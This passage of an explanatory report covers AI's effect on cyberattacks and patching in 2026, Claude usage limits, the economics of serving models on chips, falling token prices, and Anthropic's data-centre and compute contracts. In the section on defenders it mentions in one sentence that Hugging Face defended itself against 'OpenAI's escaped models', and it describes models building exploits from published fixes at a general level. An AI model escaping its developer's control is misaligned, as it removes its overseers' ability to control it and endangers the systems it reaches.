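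British officials seem to have changed their account within weeks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but Martin (2026) still found no increase in exploitation to match the surge in known flaws, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, officials reported the "marked rise" since September. This is probably partly because victims take time to discover and report attacks. The comparison had also changed, as AI-assisted attacks can rise markedly from a low base and still grow much less than the number of known flaws.

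The NCSC's description makes it doubtful that the September rise was connected to GLM-5.3, whose weights had come out only days before. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally written for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Martin, the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more exhaustive. Older open-weight models may well have been good enough for these attacks.

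Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious flaw disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and he expects an expensive period of adjustment. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because defenders may have found the flaws before attackers did.

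### Whether attackers adopt faster

Many people expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the argument of a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who says that a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data for money, can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Dave Chismon of the NCSC similarly argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker can usually retry a failed automated attack, but patients may suffer if an automated defence wrongly cuts off a hospital's computers.

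The best-equipped defenders, though, moved first at finding flaws. Mozilla was using Mythos Preview months before attackers could download anything comparable. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the results both to better models and to some integration work by Mozilla, which improved its methods of directing the models and filtering out false alarms. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models in July.

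Attackers have been quick to use AI to do familiar things more cheaply, but apparently slower to use its most advanced abilities. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw no increase by mid-September in the use of flaws unknown to the software's maker. He guessed that flaws several years old still worked well enough for criminals. The NCSC's finding that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen supports his guess.

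Defenders lose their lead between writing a fix and getting it onto users' machines. The developer has to publish the fix and then distribute it in an update, which users have to install. An attacker can learn about the flaw by studying the published fix while other people's computers are still vulnerable. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after an update to protect people who install it late, but the fix itself can reveal the flaw.

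Exploiting this interval, known as the patch gap, used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, later did something similar. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch ran the experiment offline, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the method did not work on Chrome. A real attacker would also have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

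When developers fix bugs faster, delays in installing the fixes can matter more. Before April, Mozilla fixed about 30 security bugs a month. A user who installed each fix two weeks after publication would have lacked about 15 published fixes at any given time. At April's rate, the same user would lack about 210, and would have to install fixes within about a day to get back to 15. One update can fix many bugs, and Firefox is safer afterwards than if nobody had found them. But AI has sped up finding and fixing bugs much more than installing the fixes, and users remain exposed until they install them.

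Hospitals, factories and government offices often cannot install an update the day it arrives, because they first have to check that it won't break other equipment. Some of their systems are too old to receive updates. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, named old systems and slow patching among the weaknesses that AI would excel at exploiting, according to CyberScoop. An attacker can benefit from a new model as soon as it works, but a fix protects only the organisations that have installed it. The claim that attackers adopt faster than defenders is therefore mostly right about hospitals, though it is mostly wrong about companies like Mozilla.

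Organisations may have little time to strengthen their defences. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, anyone will be able to download a model with comparable ability between about April and July 2027.

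## Claude's usage limits and the cost of running a model at scale

Anyone who downloads a strong model still needs chips to run it, and a developer that serves its own models needs enough chips for all its customers at once. For much of 2026 Anthropic did not have enough, so it restricted how much each customer could use its Claude models, even though people were willing to pay for them.

### What Anthropic limited, and when

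Individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee of $20 to $200 for Claude. The fee covers limited use in each five-hour session and, since August 2025, each week. The five-hour limit spreads demand over the day, which helps when chips are overloaded in the morning and idle at night, while the weekly limit caps total use. Anthropic told VentureBeat and subscribers that it added the weekly limits because some people shared or resold accounts and others kept Claude running in the background around the clock.

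In March 2026 Anthropic tightened the five-hour limit at busy times. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users on the free, Pro and Max plans would use up their session allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when offices in Europe and the eastern United States are both open. An Anthropic employee announced the change on X after days of complaints, and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Weekly limits stayed the same, so customers could still use their full weekly allowance by working at quieter hours.

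A month later, Anthropic publicly acknowledged to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and called compute "a constraint across the entire industry" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). It had also tried removing Claude Code, its programming agent, from the $20 plan for about 2% of new sign-ups.

Some of what users blamed on a shortage had other causes. Nolan describes three engineering mistakes that made Claude Code worse between 4 March and 20 April. One was a bug, introduced on 26 March, that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning and used up users' allowances. The bug appeared in the same week as the news about peak hours, so a customer who ran out in early April could not easily tell which was responsible.

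The best evidence that a shortage of chips was the main problem is that Anthropic raised its limits when it secured more of them. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced in May that Anthropic would rent a whole data centre and was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits the same day. The table also draws on Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), Saini's *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

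| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Session allowances run down faster at peak hours | Tighter |
| May | Claude Code's five-hour limits double, its peak-hours rule ends for Pro and Max, and API limits rise | Looser |
| 13 May | Claude Code's weekly limits rise by 50%, temporarily | Looser |
| 14 September | The temporary rise ends and a permanent 25% rise begins | Tighter than in summer, looser than in spring |
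| Late October | The five-hour limit ends for verified accounts on the $200 plan | Looser |

Anthropic presented the September change as an increase. A customer with a weekly allowance of 100 units in early May had 150 in August and 125 from mid-September. *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026), a post on the critical blog The AI Downside, pointed out that this was a quarter more than in spring but 17% less than in summer. Some subscribers had already sued, in a case that Bonifacic (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits*.

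Flat fees work better for people than for agents. A person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests as it runs tests, browses the web and calls other models. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) makes this comparison to explain why Anthropic put outside agent tools on a separate monthly credit in May. OpenAI, which had more compute, responded by offering new business customers two free months of its own coding agent.

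Usage limits were still disrupting work in November, even though most were looser than in March. Nick Patience (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, published results from a survey by the technology research company Futurum, which found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Google's Gemini.

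The 62% is a share of companies, so it can be high even when few people hit a limit. If 7% of users ran out in a given month, independently of each other, a company with 13 users would have a 61% chance that at least one of them did. Plan allowances can also run out because a customer bought a small plan. The difference between products is more informative, although Claude may have scored worse partly because its customers use coding agents more heavily.

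### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

The way chips process a request helps explain why agents use so much capacity. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process the prompt, which includes the question, any accompanying documents or instructions, and the conversation so far. All the tokens in the prompt are available from the start, so the chips can work on them in parallel. For each token, they calculate numbers that the model will later use to relate new text to that token, and they store them in a part of memory called the KV cache. The chips also have to move the model's weights from memory to the processors, but they can process thousands of tokens with each transfer, so calculation speed limits how fast prefill runs.

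In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processors must read the weights again, along with the request's entire cache. The calculation for a single token is small, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory speed therefore limits this stage, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would generate tokens hardly any faster.

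Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put numbers on both stages for Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model that was about as capable as GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, which makes 500 gigabytes. Epoch assumed that it runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, whose memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second in total. Moving all the weights to the processors once takes

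500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

If the rack served only one person, it would have to read the weights for every token and could write at most about 1,150 tokens a second. But once the weights have reached the processors, the rack can also use them to write a token for someone else. The second user adds only the time to read their own cache. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, that cache is about 280 megabytes and takes about 0.0005 milliseconds to read, a tiny fraction of the time needed to read the weights. Companies therefore serve many users together in a batch.

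If *B* users each send an 8,000-token prompt and want a 1,000-token answer, Epoch found that the calculation takes about 1.5*B* milliseconds across both stages, and moving data takes about 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. A common technique overlaps the two by processing the next batch's prompts while the memory is busy with the current batch's answers. The total time is then whichever is longer.

| Users in the batch | Time for everyone's answer | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second from the rack |
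|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 330 | 667,000 |

Going from one user to 100 slows each user by about 5% but raises the rack's total output nearly a hundredfold. At about 870 users, computing speed becomes the limit, and adding more users slows everyone down without raising total output.

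Real racks are slower than this. Epoch compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a sister model, Kimi K2.5, by the research company SemiAnalysis. It estimated that the memory works at 30% of its rated speed and the processors at 65%, and that delays such as communication between chips add another 5 milliseconds to each step. With these corrections, moving the weights takes about 2.9 milliseconds and a full step almost 8, so a lone user would get roughly 127 tokens a second. Companies recover some speed through speculative decoding, in which a small model generates candidates for the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch estimated the speedup at 1.6 to 2 times. Its final estimate for a busy rack was about 400,000 output tokens a second.

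A rack of chips costs about as much to own when idle as when in full use, so the cost of a token depends heavily on how many people are using the rack. A company that buys enough chips for weekday morning demand has racks sitting half idle at night, and it can't save the unused capacity for later. This is why Anthropic began with peak hours when limiting usage.

Long prompts make a model more expensive to run, because the cache grows in proportion to the prompt and part of the calculation grows with the square of its length. When Epoch lengthened the prompt from 8,000 tokens to 25,000, calculation became the limit at 130 users instead of 869. Agents tend to have long prompts, which include the files they have read, the commands they have run and the errors they got back.

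### How many agents the world's chips could run

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, enough for some 48,000 racks. These Blackwell-generation chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch estimated how many tokens they could generate each second if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. Dividing that estimate by 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed Epoch thinks users will accept, gives the number of agents that could generate text at the same time.

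| Prompt length | Output tokens a second | Simultaneous agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million | about 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million | about 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | about 14 million | about 4 |

The same chips can run 40 times as many agents with short prompts as with very long ones. With short prompts, the number of agents exceeds the population of the European Union. It falls to less than half the number of software engineers in the world, which Epoch puts at about 30 million, when the prompts are very long.

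These counts assume that each agent writes without a break, which comes to about 3 million tokens a day. Real agents often wait for a test to finish or a web page to load, so the chips could support more of them. The counts also leave out the other 60% of the world's capacity. On the other hand, they assume nobody uses these chips for training or research. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If every owner did the same, the count would fall from 14 million to 7 million. The best closed models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so each copy needs more of a rack.

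Epoch's estimate for very long prompts is probably too low for coding agents, perhaps several times too low. Epoch assumed that the chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch for each request. But an agent's next request mostly repeats the previous one, and a provider that has kept the cache can skip the repeated part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test based on real coding sessions in which the chips reused more than 95% of the cached context. The provider still has to store the cache and read it for every token, so long prompts remain expensive, but less so than Epoch's figure implies.

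Other estimates vary widely. In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. A year later it put the number of agents that could soon exist at nearly 2 billion, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, but this was an upper bound for agents running on cheap models. Because the ranges are so wide, the estimates are more useful for showing how strongly the number depends on the length of the prompt and the size of the model. Chips would probably run out much sooner if every office worker were given a top model with a long memory than if each were given a small chatbot.

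### Demand is growing faster than supply

In spring 2026 the world had enough chips to process the tokens people were using. Epoch cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers processed a total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, counting both prompts and answers. If there were eight prompt tokens for every output token, about 560 million of those 5 billion were output tokens, which is under 3% of what the Blackwell chips could produce per second with short prompts.

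Anthropic had access to too few chips. At the end of 2025 it was using compute equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, against 1.74 million for OpenAI. Its annualised revenue then more than tripled in under four months, to $30 billion, according to Nolan. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which would be about 60% in four months, and puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue is a rough proxy for use, because prices and products changed too, but it grew much faster than the estimated spending on compute.

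Potential demand is much greater than current use. Epoch estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 47% of engineers in a 2025 survey, used it as intensely as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, all the daily users together would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could meet either level of demand with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but would fall far short of the higher one with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

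Some of this use produced nothing. SemiAnalysis describes an internal ranking at Meta on which employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend", some by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, including prompts, and one person accounted for about 280 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Meta shut the ranking down two days after the press reported on it. Growth in tokens is therefore a poor measure of growth in useful work, though processing the wasted tokens still took up chip time.

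Both Google's token count and Exponential View's estimate for all providers had been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch expected the supply of tokens, for a model of fixed size, to grow 3.4-fold. In November, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reported faster growth, of 4.6-fold, for the kind of inference that agents need. Raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the same period. The gap probably reflects improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) counts alongside calculating speed. Memory usually limits the speed of decoding, so the 4.6-fold figure is the better guide to how many agents the chips can run.

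It is still less than half of ten. The next table shows how long demand would take to catch up with supply if demand kept growing tenfold a year. The last row starts from the spring estimate for short prompts, in which the Blackwell chips could produce about 36 times the tokens in use.

| Supply today, as a multiple of demand | Supply grows 3.4-fold a year | Supply grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
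| 2 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 3 years |
| 36 | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |

A tenfold surplus would last only two or three years. These dates aren't a forecast, because tenfold growth can't continue for long once chips are scarce. Providers will raise prices or impose limits, and customers will use less. Part of the past growth came from small, cheap models, such as those that write summaries for Google's search results, and that growth may not carry over to large models.

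Epoch expects this pressure to make the largest models more expensive. Companies would reserve them for valuable work such as coding, while most people would use smaller models that improve quickly. Usage limits like Anthropic's ration the same limited supply without changing the listed price. Anthropic has ordered more chips, power and buildings, but adding capacity is slow, so in the short run developers have to get more answers from the chips they have.

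### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

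The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, which would be 75-fold over a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold over a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, said some of the decline may be a subsidy from investors, who have been covering the companies' losses.

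Yet many customers are paying more. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to SemiAnalysis, and then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee, with exceptions on request. Axios reported that ServiceNow had also spent its whole year's token budget by mid-May. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Cloudera survey in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans in 2026 because of token costs. Cloudera sells data and AI software to such organisations. Its figure also combines companies that abandoned a project with companies that may only have chosen a cheaper model, so it doesn't show that nine in ten are retreating from AI.

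A bill depends on the price per token, the number of tokens each job uses and the number of jobs. Suppose the price per token halves in a year, but a newer model does more reasoning and uses twice as many tokens per job. Each job then costs the same as before. If staff also hand over five times as many jobs, the bill is five times as large despite the lower token price.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and measured price changes in three ways. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, and the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52%. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices dropped.

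A fall of 52% a year is about twofold, far less than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measures. The 13-fold figure is for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so it applies to a buyer who switches whenever a cheaper one appears. Zhu's index covers prices across the market, where many buyers stay with a familiar model. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline changed by two-thirds. Both studies find that prices are clearly falling, but neither gives a rate reliable enough to base a budget on.

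People also moved to stronger models and gave them longer jobs, instead of continuing to buy last year's performance. If they had asked ten times as many of the same questions at a thirteenth of the price, their total spending would have fallen by about a quarter. Agents made it easy to give models longer jobs, and by April OpenAI's business customers were spending more on agents than on ChatGPT, according to Quilici and colleagues.

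### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol

The price of a new capability further slows its spread after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task.

Suppose a task costs $10 with Astra and $1.50 with GPT-6.2 Sol, and a business would gain $5 from having it done. The business would have lost money using Astra in September, so the capability wasn't worth using for this task until November, two to three months after Astra's release and at least three months after OpenAI first had Astra working. A drug company that would gain $5,000 from the same task could have used Astra profitably in September.

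That was quicker than usual. At the early rate that Roodman and Bye measured, a price falls to 15% of its starting level in about five months, and at their average rate it takes about nine. Someone who can afford only a hundredth of the original price would wait almost two years at the average rate, though probably less in practice because the early falls are the largest. Models with equal benchmark scores may also perform differently on some jobs, so some customers will have had to stay with Astra longer.

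Cheaper models also ease the chip shortage. If the cost of a task roughly reflects the computing it needs, GPT-6.2 Sol could let OpenAI do nearly seven times as much work at Astra's level on the same chips. That increase exceeds a year's growth in the world's inference capacity for agents. The gain is smaller if OpenAI accepted a lower profit on Sol. Customers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger model launched alongside Sol, will also use some of the freed capacity.

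## Anthropic's orders for chips, power and buildings

In May 2026 Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI had built and was already running. *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*, a news article on the deal, reported a wait of less than a month for its 300 megawatts. In July Anthropic leased a data centre in Kentucky that the developer TeraWulf was still building. It is only about a third larger than Colossus 1, but it won't be in full service until early 2028.

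Anthropic could have Colossus 1 in weeks because xAI had already built it. The deal moved chips from one AI developer to another without adding to the world's supply. New capacity usually takes a year or more from signing, and much longer if the site has no power.

### What Anthropic ordered, and when it arrives

Companies describe the size of a data centre by the electric power its computers can draw. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

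Anthropic's largest orders are several times that size but spread over many years. In April 2026 it committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The investment company InterCapital describes a second April deal, for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, the AI chips Google develops with Broadcom. A later agreement with the chipmaker AMD covers up to 2 gigawatts, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*.

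The smaller contracts have clearer dates. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* gives the schedule for Kentucky. Anthropic will also use Lake Mariner, a TeraWulf campus in New York state, through Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centres. Fluidstack signed the Lake Mariner leases before Anthropic announced its part in the project, and Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) gives the original start date.

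| Contract | Signed | Size | First capacity planned | Full capacity planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, through Fluidstack | August 2025 | 378 MW | First half of 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | About 1 GW during 2026 | No date given |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | 2027 | By 2031 |
| Colossus 1 | May 2026 | 300 MW | Within a month | Within a month |
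| TeraWulf, Kentucky | July 2026 | 401 MW | Second half of 2027 | Early 2028 |
| AMD | 2026 | Up to 2 GW | 2027 | No date given |

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to a summary of its IPO prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The first capacity at the Kentucky site fits that range, and the site takes a little longer to reach full capacity.

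Developers' plans like these tend to be optimistic. TeraWulf expected to switch on the last Lake Mariner building by the end of 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks the site, expects full operation about three months later, based on the pace of the previous building and similar projects elsewhere. A similar delay in Kentucky would push full service there to around mid-2028.

By then 401 megawatts will matter less to Anthropic than it did at signing. It equaled 29% of the company's capacity at the end of 2025, but would be about 7% of the 5 to 6 gigawatts that some outside forecasts give for the end of 2026.

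Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that, about 8%, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. The total is therefore a poor guide to how soon customers will notice a difference.

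### How a cautious forecast becomes a shortage

Anthropic has to order chips, power and buildings before it knows how much it will sell. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and might be unable to pay if it ordered too much. Anthropic therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects actual growth to exceed about nine times in ten. Planning this way will usually leave it short of chips.

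A long lead time makes a forecasting error larger. Suppose a developer orders 15 months ahead, expecting demand to triple each year, but demand grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's revenue did in 2025. When the order arrives, the developer has about four times its original capacity and about 18 times its original demand. It can't correct the shortfall for another 15 months unless it finds capacity that already exists.

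At the same conference, Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's larger orders now look like the better decision. That judgment benefits from hindsight, since demand for AI coding tools surged over the preceding year. If demand had stalled, OpenAI would still have had to pay for its orders.

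### Chips, buildings and power

A working AI data centre needs chips, a building and electricity. Different companies supply them, and much of the work can go on at the same time. A rough formula for the wait is

time to service = the longest of (chips, building, power) + installation

The times in this table are rough, and those for manufacturing and power equipment reflect industry norms in 2025. Individual projects vary a lot.

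| Link | Rough time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Processor fabrication | 3 to 4 months | When the factory has a free slot |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 6 months | Alongside the processors |
| Advanced packaging | 1 to 2 months | After processors and memory are finished |
| Permits | A few months to more than a year | Once there is a site and a design |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months to first capacity | After the main permits |
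| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | Before construction, if the developer orders early |
| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more | Before construction |
| New grid connection | 1 to 7 years | After the utility accepts the request |
| Installing the chips | A few weeks to 3 months | When chips, building and power are all ready |

Chip factories build processors in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers, through many hundreds of steps. Other factories stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory. The stacks have to sit very close to the processor so that data can move between them quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two on a shared base. Without a queue, a chip would take about eight months to make from start to finish.

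Buyers of AI chips usually have to wait in a queue. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Manufacturers can add capacity for both, but a new memory plant takes years to build and equip, so a sudden rise in orders mostly makes the queue longer.

Power can take the longest. Transformers reduce the high voltage of a transmission line to a level that the data centre can use. Each large one is close to custom-made, and only a limited number of factories can make them. Before connecting a data centre to the grid, the utility must also study how the extra load would affect everyone else, and it may have to build new lines or substations. A developer can avoid that wait by burning gas on site, but there is also a queue for the turbines.

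Suppose the chips take 8 months, permits and construction 18, and a new grid connection 48, all starting at the same time, and installation then takes one month. The whole project takes 49 months, and getting the chips twice as fast or halving the construction time wouldn't shorten it. If the site already has a suitable power connection, the project takes 19 months. Permits and construction then take the longest, so faster construction is worth paying for.

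The site in Hawesville, Kentucky, was chosen because it already has transmission lines. They served an aluminium smelter, which needed enormous amounts of electricity. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), the existing lines will speed up construction, since new overhead lines can take years. TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026 and plans to have it full about two years later.

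Anthropic starts by ordering what takes longest to get. Its prospectus describes a strategy of securing data centre space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD, so it doesn't need to decide years in advance which to install. Epoch also estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a chip order that Anthropic can safely delay by a year buys roughly 30% more computing for the same price.

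Some of the planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations. Global Data Center Hub points out that some power and facility contracts run for 20 years, while the leases on Broadcom's equipment run for five. Anthropic will still be paying for the power after it has replaced the original chips several times.

A customer can also spread its orders over many sites. Several developers are building Fluidstack's five campuses for Anthropic, which total 1,428 megawatts. Permitting, power connection and construction proceed at all five sites at once, though no single campus finishes sooner.

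### Colossus and the price of speed

Colossus 1 is also the best-known example of fast construction. xAI reported that it got the first 100,000 chips running there in 122 days in 2024. The company moved into an empty appliance factory, so it already had a building on an industrial site. It brought in batteries and trailer-mounted gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. The turbines ran for months before the county issued an air permit covering 15 of them in July 2025, over strong objections from nearby residents.

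Much of the speed came from skipping slow steps or finding them already done. The 122 days also leave out the time Nvidia and its suppliers needed to make the chips. Another developer could copy the method only if it found a similar building, spare generating equipment and a tolerant regulator, and all three become harder to find as more developers look for them.

Good organisation also helps. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months after delivery to start earning money from new hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". That saving applies to nearly every project, because installation comes at the end, when everything else is ready.

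Anthropic paid heavily for short-term compute to avoid the wait. According to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. Anthropic wrote that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts. Its compute spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter.

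Anthropic doesn't name the seller of its short-term compute. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, earned almost exactly the same amount, $5.0 billion, from a single customer that quarter, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Between May and October, the two companies signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But either side can cancel the deals on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

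Anthropic plans to replace this expensive capacity with cheaper capacity as its own sites open, so the flexibility is useful if they open on time but dangerous if they are late. SpaceX is a competitor, and if it gave notice in January, Anthropic could lose some of its chips by early April, months before the Kentucky site opens.

### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though the latest rate is 2.6-fold. New capacity installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024.

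Total capacity would keep growing for some time even if chip production stopped rising. It roughly tripled in 2025, so the year's additions were about twice the capacity that existed before. If the industry had added the same amount again in 2026, the total would have grown by two-thirds.

Some of the chips that manufacturers have sold are not yet running. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were working if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. While sales grow this fast, a delay of that length means that between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI computing power sold to date is not yet in use.

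Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's supply. It was only $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Both companies can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking chips from other users, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

Anthropic and OpenAI can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. Epoch gives an example in which they start with a fifth of it and quadruple their own compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Well before that, there would be few large data centres left to take over, and the two companies could grow only as fast as factories, builders and utilities allowed.

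Anthropic may slow down sooner. If its spending kept quadrupling every year, it would need roughly $100 billion of compute in the twelve months after September 2026. The $70.7 billion it has committed for that period would cover about 70% of this, so it would have to buy the rest at short notice, probably at high prices.

### Who lends the money

Data centres cost so much that a project could stall for lack of money even with land, power and chips available. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

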